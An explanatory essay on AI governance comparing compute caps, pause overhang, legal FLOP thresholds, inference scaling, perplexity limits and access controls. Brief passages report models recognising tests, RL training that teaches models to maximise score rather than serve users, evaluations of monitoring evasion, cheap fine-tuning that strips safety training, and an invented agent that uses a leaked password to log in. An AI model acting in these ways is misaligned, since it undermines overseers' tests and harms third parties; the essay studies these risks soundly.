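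Some versions of the argument use much larger numbers. In the comments on *Against argument from overhang risk*, an essay from August 2023, one reader calculated that after three years a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much compute, then multiplied that by 64 for better algorithms and by 8 for higher spending, for a total increase of about 32,000-fold.

This estimate is too high for two reasons. The 64-fold figure would require chips to improve 4-fold every year, but at Belrose's rate they would improve only 2.3-fold over all three years. And the gains from algorithms would mostly arrive during the pause, as successive models were trained at the limit, so they shouldn't be counted in the jump at the end. The trend of 4.1-fold growth a year, which already includes higher spending, gives a jump of about 69-fold after three years. By the same reader's estimate, that is still a bigger step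 than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

### Why the jump might be smaller

AI Impacts, a research group, points out that an overhang does harm only if the limit ends suddenly (or developers find a way round it) and progress catches up with where it would otherwise have been. If a limit is stable and nobody can evade it, it hardly matters what companies would do without it.

A limit could end suddenly if it expired, a court struck it down, or a government panicked about a foreign rival. But whoever writes the rule has some control over this, and both AI Impacts and Finke suggest raising the cap in steps. After the two-year pause in the illustrative example, a regulator who raised the cap 4-fold each year would keep the compute of the largest runs two years behind for good. One who raised it 16-fold each year would let developers catch up in another two years. Neither schedule produces a jump,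 although the faster one fits four years of compute growth into two.

Developers would also need time to use what had accumulated during the pause. AI Impacts notes that each tenfold increase in training compute brings new engineering problems, so a 10²⁸ FLOP run goes better for a team that did a 10²⁷ FLOP run the year before. Developers might also have to build new data centres. According to Finke, the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, and the quickest frontier facility so far took about four months. These delays would spread the jump over perhaps a year. They protect less if developers know when the pause will end, because they can build in advance, and Finke counts this against a fixed expiry date.

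The 2023 essay objects more broadly that a pause would reduce demand for everything that goes into frontier AI, so investors would fund fewer chip factories and data centres, and fewer people would enter the field. AI Impacts observes that AI progress also leads to more progress, because better models bring in revenue, attract researchers and help with research. A paused industry would lose some of these benefits and could not simply return to its earlier trend.

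Several readers of the essay found this unconvincing because chip makers have other customers and people would still want chips to run existing models. One reader thought a pause that covered only the largest models would leave about 90% of the overhang problem. These readers' view looks more accurate in 2026 than it did in 2023, because existing models now do a lot of paid work and companies would keep buying chips to run them. The essay's objection applies much better to a long, general halt than to a two-year cap on the largest training runs.

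But the essay also has a useful way of judging how much harm a jump would do, which is to compare how long developers take to use up the overhang with how long they would have taken to pass through the same levels of capability without a pause. If both take two years, safety researchers lose none of their time with each new generation of models. If developers use up the overhang in six months, researchers lose three quarters of that time, when the models are most informative and most dangerous, although they would still have had the years of the pause to prepare.

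### Does better software need bigger runs?

How much a cap slows AI while it lasts depends largely on whether researchers can find better algorithms without ever-larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that researchers can't, or at least not as fast. To find the source of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023, they removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much extra compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all those tested cut it by less than a factor of ten combined.

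They then trained two network designs at a range of sizes. The older one, the LSTM, reads text one token after another. The transformer was introduced in 2017 and is now the basis of most language models. Its advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. It needed about 8 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a gain of about 77-fold for the training budgets of 2017 and, even for an early type of transformer, 352-fold for those of 2023.

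A second gain, from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, also grew with scale. Together, the two gains account for 88% of the reconstructed progress, measured on a logarithmic scale. For someone training with 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold over the whole period.

So part of what people call algorithmic progress is growth in compute, and that part would stop under a cap. Methods that developers already use would no longer become more valuable each year. Researchers would also find it harder to recognise good ideas whose benefits appear only in very large runs. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that regulatory limits on compute may slow algorithmic progress substantially.

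A pause seems likely to slow progress rather than stop it. If governments had frozen training budgets in 2017, researchers could still have switched to the transformer and gained the 77-fold improvement, but that gain would not have grown as it later did. The experimental evidence is quite uncertain. The largest model had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are a very long extrapolation, and the study covers neither RL training nor anything invented after 2023. The 1.7-fold rate in the illustrative table is a guess between no slowdown and a nearly complete one, and nobody has measured the real rate.

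The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, is evidence on the other side. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, always on the same hardware. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026), they have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, a 33-fold gain in 82 recorded steps. That is roughly 5-fold a year without extra chips.

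It is hard to know how much of this would help at the frontier. The competition began from a fairly plain program, and companies had probably found many of the same tricks already. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, warns that AI agents may do well on toy training problems but still fail to improve a highly optimised frontier algorithm. This warning also applies to the 52-fold speed-up that Claude achieved on Anthropic's small training program. When METR gave AI agents an already fast version of the speedrun and up to $10,000 per run, the two best models of the time improved it by only 1% and 1.5%.

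Better software might let developers keep improving their models without more compute. Scharre expected countries under chip export controls to match former frontier models after only two or three years, provided that better algorithms remained widely available. A worldwide cap would make such algorithms less available, because nobody would be testing new methods at larger scales for others to copy.

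Scharre also estimated that better chips and algorithms together cut the cost of training a model of any given ability about 1,000-fold in five years. If that continued during a pause, the abilities models had at the start would become cheap and widespread, but models would not necessarily gain new ones.

### Evidence from 2026

OpenAI's pretraining record is more informative about new abilities. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki disclosed how well the company's models predict held-out text from its own codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, where a lower loss means better predictions. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi reads the chart as showing that the loss then barely changed until GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4.

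OpenAI's models improved enormously during that plateau. Zvi attributes nearly all of the gain to training after pretraining and to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, is consistent with this view. Three of its four measures of capability show a clear acceleration, driven by reasoning models. A limit that counted only pretraining would have missed most of this progress.

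Pretraining has also sped up since then. OpenAI's chart shows a steep acceleration in 2026, and the loss had fallen to about 0.76 in the model that began to produce major mathematical results.

Zvi reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement, which Zvi doubts but does not rule out. The figures also don't separate the effect of compute from that of methods. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, so a cap might have prevented some of it. Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably bring a great many improvements in pretraining methods as soon as 2027. If that happened during a pause, a limit stated in FLOP would quickly become much less effective at limiting capability.

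METR staff spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic looking for a similar acceleration. They concluded that scores on a broad index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

A rough calculation suggests that AI could improve faster during a pause than it did before October 2025. Suppose that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, and that before then compute grew 4.1-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 2.83-fold. If total progress then became 1.9 times as fast while compute grew as before, software gains must have risen to about 26-fold a year. If they continued at that rate for two years under a cap on compute, effective compute would grow about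 660-fold, compared with 135-fold over two years of the older trend without a pause.

The result depends heavily on the estimate, however. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the acceleration falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis. An acceleration of 1.4 gives a 57-fold software gain over two years. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative.

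METR's tentative view is that AI assistance causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has every reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

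R&D compute is the computing power a company uses for all its experiments, and a cap on the size of single training runs does not limit it. Such a cap could even increase R&D compute by freeing chips that a larger run would have used. If labour (including work by AI) stayed the same, doubling R&D compute would speed up software progress by about 37%, and cutting it to a tenth would slow progress to about 35% of its former speed. Tadepalli therefore favours rules that restrict R&D compute.

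Even a cut that deep might not last, because by the same formula, about 6.6 times as much research labour would make up for it. Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model say they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the gain staff reported a few months earlier with an older model. These are informal self-reports, which METR treats with great caution, but it would not take many more gains of that size to cancel the cut.

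## Does training compute show how dangerous a model is?

Any cap on training compute is based on the assumption that the largest training runs produce the most dangerous models. For several years this was reasonable, and convenient for regulators. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that companies improved their models mainly by using more chips and electricity, which are scarce enough for governments to track. Scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its training compute and data, also let outsiders guess roughly how capable the next model would be.

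Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons why governments chose to regulate compute rather than data or algorithms: large training runs are hard to hide, governments can restrict who buys advanced chips, and a FLOP count is easy to write into law because it is a number. A developer can also work out the compute before training starts, since it knows how many chips it will use and for how long, but nobody can test the model until it exists.

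A high threshold also leaves most people unaffected. If the chips in the first section's example rent for $2 an hour each, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million, and one of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million. Few universities or start-ups would spend close to either amount.

### What the thresholds in law require

The European Union uses the lower figure and American states the higher one.

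| Law | Threshold | What a developer above it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a report when releasing the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents; companies with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework |
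| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Similar duties for large developers, with incident reports due within 72 hours |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked January 2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Report training plans and safety test results to the federal government |

None of these laws bans a training run of any size. The EU figure only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, but that is a deployment control.

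California and the EU both count compute used for RL training and fine-tuning along with pretraining, so a developer can't avoid the rules by moving compute from one of these stages to another. But *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that no existing threshold counts inference compute. Regulators also rely on the companies' own figures and have no independent way to check them.

A training compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP can miss many models. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less, including some that advanced the frontier. The figure was far below outside estimates, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), one commenter points out that the figure includes RL training, and another notes that the very largest models may have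 used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

McCandlish credits much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, also reports his view that the threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for models from large developers. Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, have recommended the opposite for the EU, raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. Both recommendations respond to real trends, since a fixed threshold catches more ordinary models as training runs grow, and dangerous models can fall below it as algorithms improve.

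### Danger below the threshold

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public model on many mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which has 37 billion parameters active for any one token and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

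Distillation lets a developer save more compute by training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In *What I learned this week*, the podcaster Dwarkesh (2025) guesses that a trillion tokens, costing about $25 million at $25 per million, might capture most of what a frontier model can do, though he says he has no idea whether a trillion is right. If it is, training a 100-billion-parameter model on those tokens would take only 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The stronger model might have taken a hundred times as much, but that compute would not count towards the new model's total.

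Distillation is one of several ways a follower can save effort. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not learn from American models and methods. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, addressed part of this problem by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million.

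Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, can cheaply change which requests a model refuses. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues undid most of the safety training in Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat with one chip and less than $200. Fine-tuning a 100-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the compute used in the first section's hypothetical pretraining run. The model's compute total would hardly change, even if the model had started helping people make weapons. Training compute measures, at best, what a model can do, and does not show whether it will refuse.

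Specialised models gain more ability in their field from the same amount of compute. ESM3, a protein-design model that the company EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A chatbot trained with that much compute would worry few people. The revoked American order therefore set a much lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. This approach works when a regulator knows in advance which field to worry about.

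### More thinking per task

In all these cases, a developer still has to train something. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) examines how extra inference can make a finished model more capable without further training.

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, illustrates the effect. The trained network alone, choosing moves without searching ahead, was rated 3,055, roughly the level of a human professional. With a search through thousands of possible continuations, the same network reached 5,185, compared with ratings in the low 3,000s for the best human players.

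To compare the two uses of compute, Ord counts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Earlier research suggested that a tenfold increase in inference often helps as much as increasing pretraining by between half an order of magnitude (about 3-fold) and a full one. He settles on a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference.

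A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is well below every threshold for general-purpose models. Suppose someone runs it with 10,000 times the usual inference compute, an increase of four orders of magnitude. If each of those is equivalent to 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute, the exponent rises to 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so Ord writes that the model might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. This estimate is sensitive to the exchange rate of 0.7.

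| Value of a tenfold increase in inference | The 10²⁴ model with 10,000 times the inference performs like | Extra inference needed to perform like a 10²⁶ model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 orders of magnitude | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10,000-fold |
| 0.7 orders of magnitude | 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | About 720-fold |
| 1 order of magnitude | 10²⁸ FLOP | 100-fold |

Using 10,000 times the usual inference compute on every task would be unaffordable, but using it on a few tasks is cheap. In the first section's example, a thousand-token answer took 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so an answer with 10,000 times the compute takes 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about one three-millionth of the compute used to pretrain the model. An attacker who needs one way into one network could easily pay for that.

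The rule has clear limits. Some of the research behind it was on board games, and all of it came before reasoning models. Extra inference helps most where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming, or where people would also need a long time to think. Ord adds that many methods stop improving beyond a certain amount of compute. Giving a model like GPT-4 100,000 times the inference might waste nearly all of it. But he observed in early 2025 that companies were raising these limits fast, and that OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

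Relying on inference has some advantages for safety. A company that needs 100 times the compute for each task can run only a hundredth as many copies of its new model on the day it finishes training. Stolen weights are worth less if the thief also has to pay for so much inference. The first AI systems to match people at a job might even cost more than the people do, which would give researchers and governments time to study them. None of this helps much against an attacker with a single valuable target, but it makes sudden, widespread effects less likely.

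Companies can also use inference to train the next model. They give a model plenty of time to think, then train a new one to produce the same answers without thinking for so long, and repeat. AlphaGo Zero learned this way, and Ord thinks language models might too, though he lists many ways it could fail. A large enough programme of this kind would cross the EU threshold. But by his reading, the Act requires oversight only once a model is deployed, so a company could make a lot of progress before anyone outside knew. He therefore favours requiring companies to disclose their current capabilities and immediate plans.

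Ord thinks that adding inference compute to the threshold would cause serious problems. A model's training compute is the same whoever runs it, but its inference compute depends on how each customer uses it, so the same model could move above and below a combined threshold as its use changed. He instead suggests two tiers, which would cover any model pretrained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and any model above a lower figure, such as 10²⁴, that its developer had trained to benefit from a lot of inference. He concedes that this is more complicated and loses some of the clarity that made thresholds attractive.

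By 2026 nearly every leading model is a reasoning model, so the second tier would cover nearly all of them, and Ord's fix would in practice be close to lowering the threshold to 10²⁴. He wrote when pretraining seemed to have stalled, but OpenAI's record shows that it has since sped up. His argument about thresholds doesn't depend on the stall, because extra inference makes a model more capable than its training compute suggests, whether or not the next pretraining run is bigger.

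### A filter or a ban

In 2024, the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker made the best-known general criticism of compute thresholds. In Ansari's summary, Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute doesn't always mean more risk, and that much of what a model can do depends on how people use it. Hooker also objected that governments had chosen their thresholds without scientific justification, and wanted any threshold to change as the field develops.

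The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which experts led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote for the state's governor in June 2025, raised milder objections. It called compute the most attractive of the measures based on a model's cost, but said that for most purposes lawmakers should combine it with other measures, such as test results and a model's actual effects. It also said they should plan for thresholds to become outdated. SB 53, which California passed three months later, lets the state's technology department recommend new definitions each year but leaves changes to the legislature.

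Defenders of thresholds concede much of this. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that compute is the best available first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, because a regulator can apply it cheaply and before the model exists. They did not think it should decide which precautions a developer must take. Matteo Pistillo and colleagues at the Institute for Law and AI take a similar view and, as Ansari reports, also want capability tests and monitoring after release. Hooker's criticism is strong against treating FLOP as a measure of danger but weaker against using it as a filter, which only has to work better than examining every model or none.

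A pause uses the same number as a limit above which nobody may train, which makes mistakes do much more harm. When the number is only a filter for deciding which models to test, the developer of a harmless model that is wrongly caught loses some weeks and pays for tests, which then reveal the mistake. Under a ban, nobody builds the model, so society loses its benefits and nobody discovers that it was harmless.

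Missing a dangerous model is bad whether the threshold is a filter or a ban. Under a filter, though, the Commission or its equivalent can still add the model by name, and developers have little reason to work hard to avoid the paperwork. A ban gives every ambitious developer a strong reason to use the methods already described to get as much ability as possible out of a run just below the limit. Those efforts make the threshold a worse guide to danger.

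Supporters of a ban could respond by setting the limit lower to leave a margin for error. Under Ord's rule, a government would have to cap training at 10^(26 − 2.8), or roughly 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, to ensure that no model performs like one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, even with 10,000 times the usual inference. OpenAI used about twice that much training compute for GPT-3 in 2020. The cap would have to be even lower to account for distillation and better algorithms.

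Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely enough can accept a compute limit that blocks many harmless models, because they would consider missing one dangerous model far worse than blocking a thousand harmless ones. But this argument depends on how great the danger is, and doesn't make compute a more accurate measure of which models are dangerous.

### Testing models, or regulating companies

A capability test measures the danger more directly than training compute does. If the worry is that a model could help an amateur make a virus or break into a power company, testers can give it tasks of that kind. It then doesn't matter how the developer trained the model or how much compute that took.

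Unlike estimates of training compute, tests have to wait until at least some of the training is done. They also find only what testers thought to look for and managed to get out of the model. Jakub Pachocki, writing for OpenAI, expects the next generation of models to recognise tests more often, which would make good behaviour during a test weaker evidence of safety. A government that wants tests still has to decide who must run them, and compute is the obvious candidate for a filter.

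In 2025, Dean Ball, who later joined OpenAI, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that regulation should target companies instead of individual models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* suggests a trigger such as a company's spending on AI research and development. A company above the threshold would have duties covering all its activities, including security, internal use of models and the handling of staff warnings. It could not avoid these duties by training a slightly smaller model, distilling a large one or spending more on inference. Banking regulators similarly supervise a bank as a whole, whatever the size of its individual loans.

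This approach suits the way companies now develop frontier AI. Much of the danger people worry about in 2026 comes from how companies use models internally and from research that isn't captured by any single training run. It would also have covered Anthropic's models below 10²⁶ FLOP without any argument about their size.

The California report questions thresholds based on a developer's general characteristics, such as headcount. A small company can build a very capable model, and a large one may do little work on AI. Spending on AI research is a better measure than headcount, but a laboratory that spends little or a thief with stolen weights could still fall below a spending threshold. Rules based on company characteristics also don't slow training unless they include a limit on it.

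SB 53 already considers both training compute and company size, reserving its heaviest duties for companies with high revenue. Anthropic recommends going further, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations that applies only to large developers. This would cover more frontier models while exempting universities. Anthropic expects the change to affect it more than most of its rivals because it believes it trains more efficiently. Outsiders can't check that, since the other companies keep their figures secret.

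### Perplexity as a speed limit

OpenAI wants a measure that reflects better methods as well as more chips. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on successive capability thresholds and pass each one only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. They called perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for the thresholds. Pachocki had argued for using perplexity eight days earlier.

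Perplexity measures how well a pretrained model predicts text. Suppose that a text is four tokens long, and that the model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability:

0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 + 2.30 = 4.60, an average of 1.15.

Perplexity is e^1.15, or about 3.2. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 3.2 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

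OpenAI reports "log-perplexity", which is another name for the average loss. If its figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's 0.99 means that the model gave the correct token a probability of about 37% (a geometric average). GPT-4's 0.91 means 40%, and the more recent 0.76 means 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, or about 50%, though he doesn't know what they will be. These small improvements matter because models already predict the easy tokens well. To predict the rest, a model may have to follow an argument or understand what a program does.

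A better algorithm lowers a model's perplexity even if training compute stays the same, so a perplexity limit would catch progress that a compute threshold misses. Zvi quotes a METR staff member, posting as Tenobrus in a personal capacity, who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason. Developers can also measure perplexity repeatedly during pretraining and stop at an agreed value.

Pachocki's first condition for continuing past a limit would be better ways to monitor models, such as a method to replace reading their written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not specify the first limit or give a date.

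Companies can't yet compare their scores, as Pachocki admits and Microsoft's AI chief has also pointed out. OpenAI measures loss on its own private code, and another company would use other data. Even on the same text, the average loss per token depends on how a model divides the text into tokens. If a passage has a total loss of 100, a model that divides it into 100 tokens scores 1.00, and one that divides it into 80 tokens scores 1.25, though both predict the passage equally well. Measuring loss per character on a shared test set would fix much of this.

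Pachocki also warns that nobody knows how low the loss can go, because part of any text is unpredictable. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code is 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error. If it is 0.30, the same fall removes about a sixth. So companies can't tell in advance how much improvement each limit allows.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected to basing a limit on loss, mainly because loss does not account for RL training. He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures.

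| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though their losses were almost the same. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, so a 22-point gain equals more than 18 months of progress at the frontier. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound.

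He also expects companies to game the number once something depends on it. For example, a developer could keep the measured loss above the limit by leaving the most useful material out of pretraining and teaching it to the model later.

Kaplan also worries that the limit could make models less safe. Companies that could not improve pretraining would rely more on RL training, and a model trained on badly designed tasks may learn to maximise its score instead of doing what people want. Anthropic's recent models provide some evidence for this. The company's automated measure of misaligned behaviour falls as the pretrained models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. However, that is only four models, and Kaplan warns that models' growing awareness of being tested complicates the result.

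The objection about RL training is decisive against a limit based on loss alone, but OpenAI did not propose one, and Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity doesn't measure the gains from reasoning. Kaplan's examples also come from the plateau in OpenAI's pretraining, and a perplexity limit would have been much more relevant to 2026 models than to 2024 models.

Kaplan would use a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research instead of a single limit. Auditors working inside the companies would check the results, and companies would wait for a period before using a new model to develop its successor. This approach would cover RL training and much of what loss doesn't measure. But most of these checks can be run only once a capable model exists, and by then someone could already steal it.

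## Why do some hold that access matters more than training?

Kaplan's capability index, like FLOP and perplexity, measures the model by itself. Many people think this is the wrong thing to measure, because the same model can be harmless in one company and dangerous in another. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model harms the world only through its outputs and actions.
2. What those lead to depends on who uses the model, which tools and permissions it has, and what safeguards surround it.
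3. People can change all of these without touching training.
4. So control belongs on access and use, and not on training.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, since weights do nothing until somebody runs them. But the three premises show only that limiting access can reduce harm. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that the people running a model can keep deciding what it has access to, however capable it becomes. Supporters seldom state this assumption, and most of the serious objections are about it.

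### One model in three settings

In an invented example, a wholesaler pays its suppliers by bank transfer. Each year, fraudsters posing as suppliers send it 20 emails, each asking for the next $40,000 payment to go to a new account. The company's AI model accepts one in ten as genuine, so it makes two mistakes a year wherever it runs.

A clerk pastes each email into a chat window and asks whether it looks genuine. The model can only produce text, so the clerk still has to make the payment. If the clerk notices three in four of the model's mistakes, the expected loss is 2 × 0.25 × $40,000 = $20,000 a year.

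Now the company gives the same weights its credentials, so the model can read the inbox and send payments as an agent. Nobody checks the payments before they go out, and the expected loss rises to $80,000. The company could buy a better-trained model that makes half as many mistakes. Or it could set its payment system to block payments to any new account until an employee has phoned the supplier on a known number. If the call catches 95% of the frauds, the loss falls to 2 × 0.05 × $40,000 = $4,000.

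| Setting | Expected loss from this fraud each year |
|---|---|
| Chat window, clerk makes the payments | $20,000 |
| Agent with company credentials | $80,000 |
| Same agent, model makes half as many mistakes | $40,000 |
| Same agent, phone call before paying a new account | $4,000 |

The phone call leaves a tenth of the loss that the better model leaves. The call even makes the agent safer than the chat window, so a model with wider access and a good check can be safer than one with narrow access and a careless reader.

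In the third setting, the agent also has open internet access. It can create accounts, write to strangers, and download and run programs. If told to investigate a disputed invoice, it might find a supplier's password in an old leak and log in to look. That would harm people outside the company. The phone call would not prevent it, and the company's bank balance would no longer limit the damage. Restricting the agent to a list of approved websites would help, but it would also remove most of the benefit of open access.

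Every access control gives up some usefulness for safety. Snover's *AI Safety Is a Category Error* describes an extreme case in which a system can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", so it doesn't matter how clever the model inside it is. That is correct, but few companies would pay for a frontier model to do this. Access makes agents useful, so companies will always have a reason to grant more of it.

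### Why the request is not enough

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for the second premise in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They point out that a phishing email is usually just an email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks someone to click on a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by making it refuse to write emails, including ordinary marketing.

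Even a model that never wrote anything false could help with disinformation. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did. A propagandist could ask a truthful model for accurate summaries of the news and add misleading context afterwards.

People who think access matters more than training want most defences placed where attacks reach their targets. Email scanners and lists of malicious websites stop phishing no matter who wrote it. A company that hosts a model can also review an account's past requests, and hundreds of requests reveal far more about someone's intentions than one does.

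They still want models to refuse to produce material that is harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children. Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to accidents. This limit is important in 2026, when many people worry about agents doing harm that no user asked for. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, sensibly argues that some precautions belong in the model and others around it, and that blanket rules don't help.

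Their example of biological weapons could even support limits on training. They say most of a terrorist's questions would look like ordinary biology, so a model could avoid helping only by refusing all help with bioengineering. If that's true, the remaining remedies are to check who the user is or to keep the ability out of the model.

### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to loss of control. They divide the feared sequence into two steps. First, greater capability gives AI systems more power, meaning the ability to change their environment. Then that power leads to people losing control. Those who fear superintelligence usually doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they try to align the powerful systems that result. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep rising indefinitely,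 but they think people can stop capability from turning into power.

Proponents of access controls take most of their methods from older kinds of engineering. Under the principle of least privilege, each program gets only the access its task requires. A circuit breaker stops a system that crosses a set limit. Designers can make actions reversible, and simpler, more reliable systems can supervise complicated ones. Proponents don't recommend that a person approve every action, because reviewers start approving without reading, or companies lose business to rivals that skip the step. The wholesaler's phone call avoids these problems because few payments go to new accounts.

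Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose some deployment controls, including strict licensing of model releases. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), also for the Knight Institute, they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier, so licensing would gain little time while giving governments a lasting say over what people may publish and build. They favour resilience measures instead, such as helping schools, hospitals and power companies find their own security flaws, and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

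Much of this doesn't limit anyone's use of AI, so people can agree that training is the wrong place to intervene and still disagree about whether to restrict models, users or neither.

### Motors, blenders and aircraft

The AI researcher Andrew Ng wants governments to regulate applications instead of technology. He made the case in TIME in August 2024, while opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have made AI developers liable for some harms. An electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and Ng thinks no motor maker can guarantee what customers will build. He thinks it makes more sense to regulate the blender than the motor. In *Keep open source free*, Ng says that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, shares this view. They count a model as technology, and a medical device that uses the model to talk to patients as an application.

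LeCun had told AFP much the same in 2021, according to The Star's *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech*. PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn* reported that two years later he called regulating AI research and development "incredibly counterproductive". He was less absolute before the US Senate, where he welcomed work with regulators on transparency requirements and testing standards, and accepted that not every model should be open (LeCun, 2023, *Testimony of Yann LeCun*).

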